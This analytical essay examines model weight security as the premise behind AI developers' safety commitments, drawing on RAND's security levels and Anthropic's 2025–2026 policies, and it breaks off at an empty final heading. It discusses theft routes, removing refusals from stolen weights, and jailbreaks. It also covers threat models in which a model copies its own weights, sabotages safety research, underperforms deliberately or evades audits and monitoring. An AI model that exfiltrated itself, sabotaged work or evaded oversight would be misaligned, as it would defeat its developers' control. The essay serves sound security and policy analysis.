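# Model weight security as the assumption behind AI developers' other safety commitments

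## What model weights are and what a thief gains

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish plans for keeping those models from causing serious harm. They promise to block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who abuse a model. Some also promise to give a new model to vetted users before the public gets it, or to stop training or release if the risks grow too large. Twelve companies published or updated such a plan in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Most of these promises concern what a developer does with a model that it alone controls. Model weight security protects that control by stopping anyone else from copying the files that make up the trained model. If it fails, whoever has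 the copy is not bound by the developer's promises.

### The files and where they sit

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network produces useful answers, and the final weights contain what the model has learned. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's description of them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files".

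Model weights are large files that are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The size of the files helps defenders somewhat, because transferring terabytes takes time and monitoring software can detect it. Research ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak from a company in a brief conversation, whereas weights can stay on a few guarded servers.

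Running a stolen model takes far fewer resources than training one. RAND named two requirements: computing power for inference (generating answers) and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and modifying the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. That requirement would stop many hobbyists but is unlikely to stop a technology company or a government.

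Every place where a model runs needs a copy of its weights, so a developer can't simply keep them locked away. RAND distinguished five settings that need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the research environment where staff modify it, the servers for the company's own use, the servers that answer the public, and the machines of any outside organisation that runs the model itself. Some of these are much more exposed than others. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, explains that training tends to happen on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control. Inference is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, and the same unchanged weights may serve millions of requests. In her conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers' laptops still held weights, though she expected this to become less common.

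Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the system has to decrypt them during use because the chips need the actual numbers to compute. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap that "confidential computing" is meant to close. The technique runs the model inside a sealed area of the processor that the operating system and the cloud company's administrators cannot read. It matters to cloud companies as well as developers, because cloud companies host many commercial models. Irregular, a security company that published a paper on the method with Anthropic, makes clear that the weights are still unencrypted inside the sealed area, so the protection fails if someone breaches it. The technique also protects only the copies inside such an area. RAND counted additional, less secure copies as a separate route of attack, since a thief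 needs only one copy.

### How a developer can lose a model

Weight theft means taking a copy of a model's weights without permission. Outsiders may do it by breaking into the network, tampering with equipment before delivery or entering a building. Insiders already have access through their work, and the experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that they are a significant source of risk. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer who was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. He took chip designs and software rather than weights, but the case shows how much an employee can take. An outsider can also gain an insider's permissions by taking over an employee's laptop.

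A leak makes the weights public, whether by accident or deliberately. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of covert theft as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. According to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

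In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. It would need to be able to operate computers, have some access to its own files and act against its developer's wishes. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on defence against the most capable states, argues that security teams should treat advanced models as a new kind of insider threat. She expects containment to buy time against a system far more intelligent than people, but not to work indefinitely.

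Distillation only partly belongs on this list, because a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without taking the weights. RAND included it among the ways to attack a model because the result can mimic the original. Defending against it is a different problem, though, since the answers are the product that the developer sells. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that even tamper-resistant hardware around the weights would not prevent distillation.

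### What changes once someone has a copy

When a user sends a request to a commercial model, it goes to the developer's servers, where filters may scan both the question and the answer. The developer may also log the exchange, and can close the account if a pattern of abuse emerges. These measures are called deployment safeguards. They work while the developer runs the model, and they are part of the software around the weights. A thief who loads the weights onto other machines does not have to defeat these safeguards, because they are absent unless the thief installs them.

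Tse and colleagues examined the same problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. They took an existing risk-management framework for advanced AI and looked for the measures that assume the developer stays in control. For models of intermediate risk, the framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how people deploy it. All three measures fail once the weights are public, because people can then run the model without going through the developer. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations that can accompany an open release.

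Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this training alters the weights themselves, so a stolen copy will at first refuse much as the original did. But whoever holds the weights can continue the training, and a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove the refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. Tse and colleagues add that the attacker need not collect these examples, since the model can generate them when prompted. Attempts to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge are also fragile. In one result that they cite, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods of this type.

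Weight theft is worse than a jailbreak, in which a user gets past a model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt. A jailbreak produces harmful behaviour temporarily, on the developer's own servers, where the company may notice and respond. A thief who retrains the stolen model to remove its refusals has a permanently unrestricted copy and can distribute it.

The more durable defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but caution that it may also reduce useful abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. Related tasks could still suffer, since a model that has read little virology will presumably help virologists less. Filtering also doesn't stop a thief from giving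 the model the missing information while it runs, through a search tool or a set of documents.

A developer that finds a flaw in a model can correct it for every user of the hosted version, but it cannot correct or recall a stolen copy. If copies appear in public, hosting sites can remove them, which deters casual users but not determined ones. Later holders also do not need the original thief's skills. A professional team can remove the model's refusals once and pass on the result, and people who could never have done that work can then run the modified model.

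Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the chips to run it, the data used to train it, or most of the developer's expertise, although an expert can infer some of the developer's methods from the files. The theft also doesn't provide the means to build a successor, so the stolen model loses value as better models appear.

In one respect, though, the theft of a closed model is worse than an open release. Tse and colleagues explain that a developer can accept a higher level of dangerous ability in a model that stays behind its safeguards, because restricted access reduces the risk. Before an open release, a developer should assess the most dangerous abilities a well-resourced group could draw out of the weights. A closed model may pass only the less demanding test and then be stolen, which exposes it to the kind of misuse the stricter test is meant to assess.

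### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The likelihood of theft depends on the attacker and the defences, and RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for both. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques that could help someone steal the weights. Four of the nine categories of vectors cover familiar computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, supply chains and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The vectors range from exposed passwords to a military takeover of the site. RAND found evidence that most of them had been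 used, though not necessarily against AI companies.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since even excellent software security does not stop a bribed employee. RAND therefore defined its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that the whole system should withstand, and listed measures for each. The levels are cumulative. The operation sizes below come from RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

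| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
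| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
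| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

No level guarantees that a system will stop an attack. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker. At SL4, this applies only to "most standard operations", and at SL5, one could plausibly claim that the system stops most top-priority ones. Each level also leaves some attackers out of scope. SL2 does not cover insiders, for instance, and SL3 does not cover the state operations for which SL4 and SL5 exist. RAND left it to others to judge which level a given model needs.

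RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) then presented a design for SL5 facilities that developers could build with proven technologies. The design is only for running finished models, with fixed software, restricted physical access and few outside connections, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is progress, but it does not give a company a way to protect a model at SL5 while selling it to millions of people over the internet.

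RAND's feasibility estimates for each technique apply to a single operation, and the report notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises quickly as n grows. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 type in a year. They spread these over many targets, but a leading AI model is an attractive one.

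### When one commitment depends on another

A safety plan can include excellent filters and still fail because of a theft. To say how far a given promise is exposed to this, it helps to split its chances into two cases:

P(commitment holds) = P(no theft) × P(holds given no theft) + P(theft) × P(holds given theft)

All the terms refer to the same period, such as the time during which the model remains dangerous in the wrong hands. A commitment depends on weight security to the extent that the last factor, P(holds given theft), is low. Rearranging the formula shows why:

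P(commitment holds) = P(holds given no theft) − P(theft) × [P(holds given no theft) − P(holds given theft)]

The bracket measures how much a theft reduces the chance that the commitment holds. If a promise is equally likely to hold with or without a theft, the bracket is zero and weight security is irrelevant to it. A promise to publish test results before release is close to this case. A promise to keep dangerous users away from a model by closing their accounts is near the other extreme, because P(holds given theft) is almost zero. However good the monitoring is, that promise is hardly more likely to hold than the weights are to remain secure. Weight security is then a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the plan fails if the assumption is false. Filtering the training data lies between these extremes, because it still has some effect on the thief's copy.

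If a model is stolen, a developer that has promised to pause can still keep its promise by stopping its own work, while the thief carries on with the stolen model. The commitment then "holds" in the sense that the developer did what it promised, but it may have failed completely in its purpose, which was to prevent or delay a danger. The formula is informative only if "holds" means achieving that purpose, because a company can keep almost any promise about its own conduct even after someone else copies the weights.

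The last factor also depends on who the thief is. A leak gives the model to everyone, including people whom filters and bans would have stopped. A foreign intelligence service may keep its copy secret and use it for its own cyber operations. A promise to keep the model from amateur criminals could then survive, but a promise to preserve a lead over rival states would not. P(holds given theft) is therefore an average over possible thieves, weighted by how likely each is to succeed. Securing the weights against criminals but not against states makes theft less likely and gives the most capable attackers more weight in that average.

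## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards and the attackers they left out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had never applied to a model before. It announced them on 22 May (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). ASL-3 combines deployment safeguards against people who want help with weapons with security against most thieves who do not work for a government. Anthropic also published a list of the attackers it did not expect to stop, and it lengthened that list eight days before the release.

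### Why Anthropic adopted filters and security together

ASL-3 comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that Anthropic first published in 2023. The plan consists of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which require the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The level that mattered for Opus 4, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

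Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related test tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

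The main deployment safeguard is a set of filters, which are separate language models that read each request and answer in real time and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model's refusals and the filters. Anthropic's experts advised that making such weapons is slow and prone to failure, so an attacker would need a model's help many times over a long period. The filters are therefore not designed to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also monitors past conversations, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and watches forums and black markets for new ones. When it learns of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the filters within "days to weeks".

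Anthropic acknowledged that none of this would apply to a stolen copy. The thief would have "persistent and unfettered access", which the long, repeated exchanges in Anthropic's threat model require. Under the previous standard, ASL-2, security only had to stop most opportunistic attackers. If Anthropic had added strong filters but kept that standard, determined criminals could have avoided the filters by stealing the model. Strong security without filters would have been just as incomplete, because people could have asked the hosted model for help.

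Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states this dependence in a footnote. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has to show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. According to the footnote, passing this test may be "difficult or impossible" if the weights are released, because further training can probably remove the safeguards easily.

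Under the policy, Anthropic also accounts for theft when it measures what a model can do. Testers have to assume that a jailbreak or a theft is possible, so they examine versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also leave some margin in case someone steals the model and improves it in the following months. The tests give Anthropic a rough estimate of what a thief would gain, but they don't reduce that gain.

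Security took priority over the filters during training. Attackers can steal a model before its release, so Anthropic could continue training models at this level once the ASL-3 security measures were in place, even if the filters were not ready. Without adequate security, it would have to pause training comparable or stronger models and, as a last resort, delete the weights. The policy also required internal procedures and practice exercises for security incidents involving weights.

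### The attackers in scope and out of scope

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To meet it, the company added more than 100 controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. Version 2.2 of the policy defines "most attackers" by dividing attackers as follows.

| Type of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
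|---|---|---|
| Outsiders not working for a state | Politically motivated hackers, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws |
| State programmes | Those using broad, untargeted techniques | Those that target Anthropic specifically, for example through new attack methods or a compromised insider |
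| Insiders | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and those compromised by a state |

Among outside attackers, the division between those covered and those left out resembles RAND's SL3. Anthropic justified leaving out state attackers by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state weapons programme already employs experts, who may learn little from a model that is useful to a science graduate. Anthropic's policy has a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not require the ASL-4 protections linked to that threshold.

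This reasoning is sound for a government that steals the model only for its own weapons programme. It doesn't cover a government that gives the copy to an armed group or fails to protect it from being stolen again. In either case, the inexperienced people whom CBRN-3 is about could get the model. The reasoning also leaves out other motives for theft, such as catching up in AI research. Anthropic's case for excluding state attackers therefore depends on both how much the model could teach them and what they would do with the weights.

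### The amendment of 14 May 2025

In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and a new category of "sophisticated insiders".

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition is based on access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no training in espionage and no foreign contacts would qualify. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who lack such access and would have to obtain it before taking anything. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to withstand insiders in general.

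On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote. The revision let Anthropic meet the standard without showing that its controls would stop the people best placed to steal a model. The controls on these employees stayed in place. Anyone who wants access to the weights still has to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. In its announcement of ASL-3, Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

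The exclusion also complicates the promise about outsiders. Criminal hackers are in scope, and the first attack route Anthropic listed was compromising employees' devices, including those of privileged engineers. To keep its promise about criminals, Anthropic therefore needs controls that withstand the misuse of privileged accounts. A real employee is harder to stop than a hacker using an employee's account, because the employee knows the procedures and may be able to persuade a colleague to approve a request. Anthropic also listed coercion of employees as a route it had considered. If a criminal gang coerced an engineer with access to the weights, the gang would be in scope but the engineer would not, and it is unclear from the policy which rule applies.

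### Jailbreaks compared with theft

Anthropic gave three reasons for the amendment in the changelog, which is reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One was that the CBRN-3 threat models involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the model's weights.

That is plausible as a claim about frequency. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, but a thief has to get past the company's security and may then keep the copy private. In its own testing, Anthropic had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, although experts needed considerable effort to find universal ones.

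But the harm also depends on how long the access lasts, and Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but not a leak. A simple comparison uses the expected number of weeks of open access that each year adds:

Jailbreaks: number per year × weeks until the fix

Leaks after theft: P(theft in a year) × P(publication given theft) × weeks for which the model remains dangerous

Suppose that two universal jailbreaks appear each year and each lasts three weeks, giving six weeks of access. Suppose also that the annual chance of theft is 5%, that half of all thieves publish the weights, and that the model remains dangerous for three years, or 156 weeks. The expected access from leaks is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 156, or 3.9 weeks. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that equally many people use each route, but they illustrate how jailbreaks could be 80 times as frequent as leaks and cause only about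 one and a half times as much exposure.

The duration of access matters even more because Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 allows an attacker up to a year to work on a weapon. Fixing a jailbreak after three weeks could interrupt such a project until the attacker found another, while someone with a leaked copy of the model could work without interruption.

Many people can also get unfiltered access without a jailbreak or a theft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The episode partly supports Anthropic's view, since unfiltered access on this scale came from the company's own systems rather than stolen weights. However, Anthropic controlled the model and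 could apply the filters once it found the gap.

### The number of possible thieves

Anthropic also argued that employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the level of risk, because there might be relatively few of them. A small group is easier to vet and supervise, and each member would risk their career and prison by stealing the weights. If the group is small enough, the chance that any of them does so in a given year may be very low.

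The size of the group affects the probability of a theft but not the damage, because one employee can publish the files to everyone. A small group may also help a hostile government or criminal gang, which has fewer people to identify and needs to recruit or threaten only one or two of them. Anthropic did not publish the number of employees with access, how many others could request it, or an estimate of the risk they posed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether the risk was as small as the changelog implies.

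### Theft and AI research

The remaining argument concerns a different ability, which the policy calls AI R&D-4. A model with this ability could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company said its threat models for this ability "generally do not depend on model weight theft". They involve a model that sabotages work inside the company, for example by interfering with the training of its successors. A model could do that without leaving Anthropic's servers, so stopping human thieves would not prevent it.

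Yet the policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model at AI R&D-4, and that standard is mostly about preventing theft. Anthropic could reply that some of the same controls also restrict what a model can do inside the company. That would explain why it wanted the controls, but theft would still matter, because a rival that stole such a model could run many copies of it as junior researchers and speed up its own work, possibly with weaker safeguards.

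The policy's next threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. For these, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. The company thus accepted that a model with strong research abilities is a target for governments. But it required only ASL-3 security for models between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, even though a model just below the upper threshold would be almost as attractive to steal. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic again named weight theft and malicious insiders among the risks of automated research, although at a higher level of ability than AI R&D-4.

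Sabotage by the model is a good reason to add other protections for AI research. But the security standard also has to keep research models away from rivals, so sabotage is a weak reason for the standard to exclude attacks by insiders.

### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic's customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run in data centres that Anthropic does not own. Habryka (2025) argued in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that this arrangement probably put the company in breach of its policy.

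Habryka's argument starts from the scope list, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at cloud companies. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team could gain almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It might alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different server. Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights from a running machine. As evidence, he cited Anthropic and Irregular's paper on confidential computing, because most of the protections it recommends were not standard practice in data centres.

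Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also did not regard Anthropic's use of cloud companies as especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker and, in his view, did not provide it.

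Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, wrote that the amendment put the scenario out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. At this level of ability, he mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

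Habryka objected that almost nobody would read "insider" that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure and did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. The difference matters for Anthropic's claim that few people could steal the model. If each person independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 1% for 100 people and about 22% for 2,500.

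Karnofsky narrowed his position later in the discussion, saying he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead. On his reading, the safeguards were meant to cover partner employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

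The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading of "insider". The footnote defining the term is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate requirement covers models that run in a partner's environment. In its activation report, Anthropic wrote that partners must implement equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. The exchange did not settle the factual question of whether those controls would defeat a team acting on an executive's orders. Clinton and Karnofsky offered assurances, while Habryka inferred weaknesses from general knowledge of data centres.

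A theft by a cloud company would also do different damage from the kind ASL-3 was mainly designed to prevent. Google, which develops its own models, would have little reason to give a stolen Claude model to terrorists but strong reasons to keep it secret and use it to compete with Anthropic.

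## Anthropic's 2026 policy and its risk reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy behind ASL-3 as version 3, which it had amended four times by July. The safeguards in the 2025 policy applied regardless of what other developers did. A table in version 3 separates what Anthropic expects to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. A standard for stopping state attackers now appears only among the recommendations for all leading developers, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

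### Why Anthropic separated plans from recommendations

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk from AI depends on what several developers do, so one careful company cannot keep it low. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on advanced models. The company had not yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay its work in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

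The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite acknowledged that the old policy had easily given the impression that Anthropic promised to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi endorsed TIME magazine's description of the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge.

The argument about rivals applies better to a pause than to security. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, but stronger security makes its model harder to steal even if rivals don't match it. The benefit is smaller if a rival has an equally capable model with weaker protection, because a thief can steal that one instead. This doesn't apply to a developer whose best model is more capable than any rival's, and state attackers have the most reason to target that developer. Anthropic could reply that strict security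 slows researchers and therefore works like a partial pause.

### The thresholds that mention theft

Version 3 also drops the lists of required controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Instead, it describes the "strong argument" about safety that a developer should be able to make at each capability threshold. At three of the four thresholds, this argument has to cover theft of weights.

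| Ability of the model | Recommendation on theft for all leading developers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Show that theft will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; take precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
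| Replaces the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Show the same for better-resourced attackers; security roughly at RAND's SL4 | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on specific threats |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Show the same for teams backed by leading states, and for insiders with the fullest access; security roughly at SL4 | Exploratory "moonshot" security projects; central records of all critical AI development |

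For known weapons, Anthropic plans to do more than it recommends, since ASL-3 covers more than opportunistic theft. However, it promises only to maintain the ASL-3 controls, not that they will succeed. Anthropic (2026) writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". If attackers improve faster than the controls, Anthropic can keep this promise while theft becomes more likely.

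Anthropic's plan falls short of its own recommendation for new weapons. The plan's minimum, ASL-3, does not cover the state hackers whom SL4 is meant to stop. In 2025, Anthropic justified this exclusion by arguing that its model would add little to a state weapons programme. That reason no longer applies to a model that crosses the new-weapons threshold, because such a model would, by definition, replace experts whom a well-funded programme struggles to recruit. The plan's minimum nevertheless stays the same. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons but makes no such forecast for new ones.

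A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. The 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security for such models, but version 3 commits Anthropic only to funding and completing research into protection against the strongest attackers.

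Even the recommendation may be too weak for its purpose. Under it, developers would show that theft will not make a team backed by a leading state significantly more dangerous. SL4 does not cover those states' top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

Anthropic lets the required level of security vary. Developers need to defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but participants in the regime need not defend against each other. This makes sense if a participant that stole a model would still have to run it under the same safety rules. The policy also means that an agreement between governments could replace some of the security. The agreement would need a way to detect a participant that stole a model and used it secretly. Otherwise, the others would have given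 up protection without being able to check that the rules were being followed.

### The load-bearing claims of February 2026

Under version 3, Anthropic also publishes an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. One chapter covers sabotage by AI systems, such as a model secretly weakening safety research. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible, and listed 13 claims the conclusion depended on, with examples of events that would undermine each. The list below condenses these claims. In it, an "alignment audit" is a set of tests for whether a model has harmful goals or tendencies.

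| Load-bearing claim | Example of an event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Every widely used new model has had an alignment audit | Broad use of a newly retrained model |
| Anthropic knows of no further dangerous, consistent goals in the model | Major concerning findings in a new audit |
| The audit methods can find dangerous goals | A test model that evades all the methods |
| Ability tests can detect skills, such as deception, that would defeat the audit | A new technique that more than halves the model's failure rate on a sabotage test |
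| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | A large improvement in reasoning, or much more reasoning outside readable text |
| The model is not performing far below its expected ability | Scores on risky tasks that decline during training without a clear harmless cause |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Use in a risky setting that fewer than 25 technical staff can observe |
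| The model has no new abilities that would defeat outside safeguards | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | A critical function that models perform almost alone, without close expert review |
| Ordinary security makes hidden software backdoors difficult | A similar model that inserts a lasting backdoor undetected |
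| Ordinary security makes exfiltration of weights difficult | A similar model that can extract weights or equally protected data of similar size, or the discovery of further security weaknesses |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that a government using Claude relies on any such AI system in this way |
| Progress is gradual | A new model with a fivefold increase in one form of training, or gains equal to five times the computing power |

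The row on weights covers theft by the model itself. A break-in by people would count only if it revealed a weakness that made undetected exfiltration look easier. Because the trigger is a discovery, a theft that nobody noticed would make the claim false without prompting Anthropic to reconsider its conclusion.

The argument depends less on the claim than the claim's label suggests. When Anthropic assessed self-exfiltration, it rated the extra security around the weights as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It rated monitoring of internal use "moderate", because Opus 4.6 would probably have to plan the theft in its visible reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It gave the same rating to the model's apparent lack of any motive to escape and to the limited harm that could be done by an escaped copy, which would have to pay for or steal computing power and keep itself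 running. Anthropic suggested that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it, presumably because the attempt would alert the company.

These other supports do not help against a human thief, who has a motive and may already have the computers. Anthropic recognised one connection between the two cases. An escaped model might run on a poorly protected server, and criminals could steal it from there. This could happen even if the model fails to operate on its own.

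The chapter on known chemical and biological weapons has no similar table, although theft would weaken its argument more. Anthropic wrote there that its case rested on several key assumptions, and it listed seven things it monitors, including new jailbreaks, differences between cloud platforms, and whether its rewards for reporting jailbreaks are high enough. None of the seven is specifically about weight security, even though a thief would escape the filters that most of this monitoring is meant to check.

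In discussing theft in its chapter on automated research, Anthropic wrote that successful future attacks could lead to models that people deliberately misuse, give malign goals or handle "in ways that undermine other safety measures". Anthropic thus directly acknowledged that weight security supports the rest of the plan, and it presented this as a reason to strengthen security as models approach the automated research threshold.

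### Ten controls and the attackers they face

In an appendix, Anthropic listed ten notable security controls that hinder theft at different stages. Several make it harder to take over an employee's computer or account. Staff devices run only approved software, logins require physical keys that do not work on fake websites, and only Anthropic-managed devices can connect to systems containing weights. Two others limit the use of stolen credentials. Privileged cloud accounts need a fresh login every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations.

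An attacker who gets further has to cross barriers between parts of the network and get a second employee's approval to access the weights. Cloud settings prevent anyone from saving the weights outside Anthropic's protected area, and the network limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take more than two days to copy out. That delay allows more time for the tenth control, central monitoring for unusual activity, to detect the copying.

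The controls do much less to stop an employee who already has access. Such a person has an approved device, a valid key and the right network location, so only the second approver, the limits on copying and the monitoring still constrain them. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to keep these insiders out of scope. Anthropic also named physical attacks among the six categories it had considered, but none of the ten controls mainly protects buildings or machines. Anthropic listed only notable measures, so others may exist.

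Anthropic keeps for testing some versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, and it gives them the same level of protection as the originals. A thief who took one could skip the retraining needed to remove an original model's refusals.

### Whether the February ratings allow for theft by states

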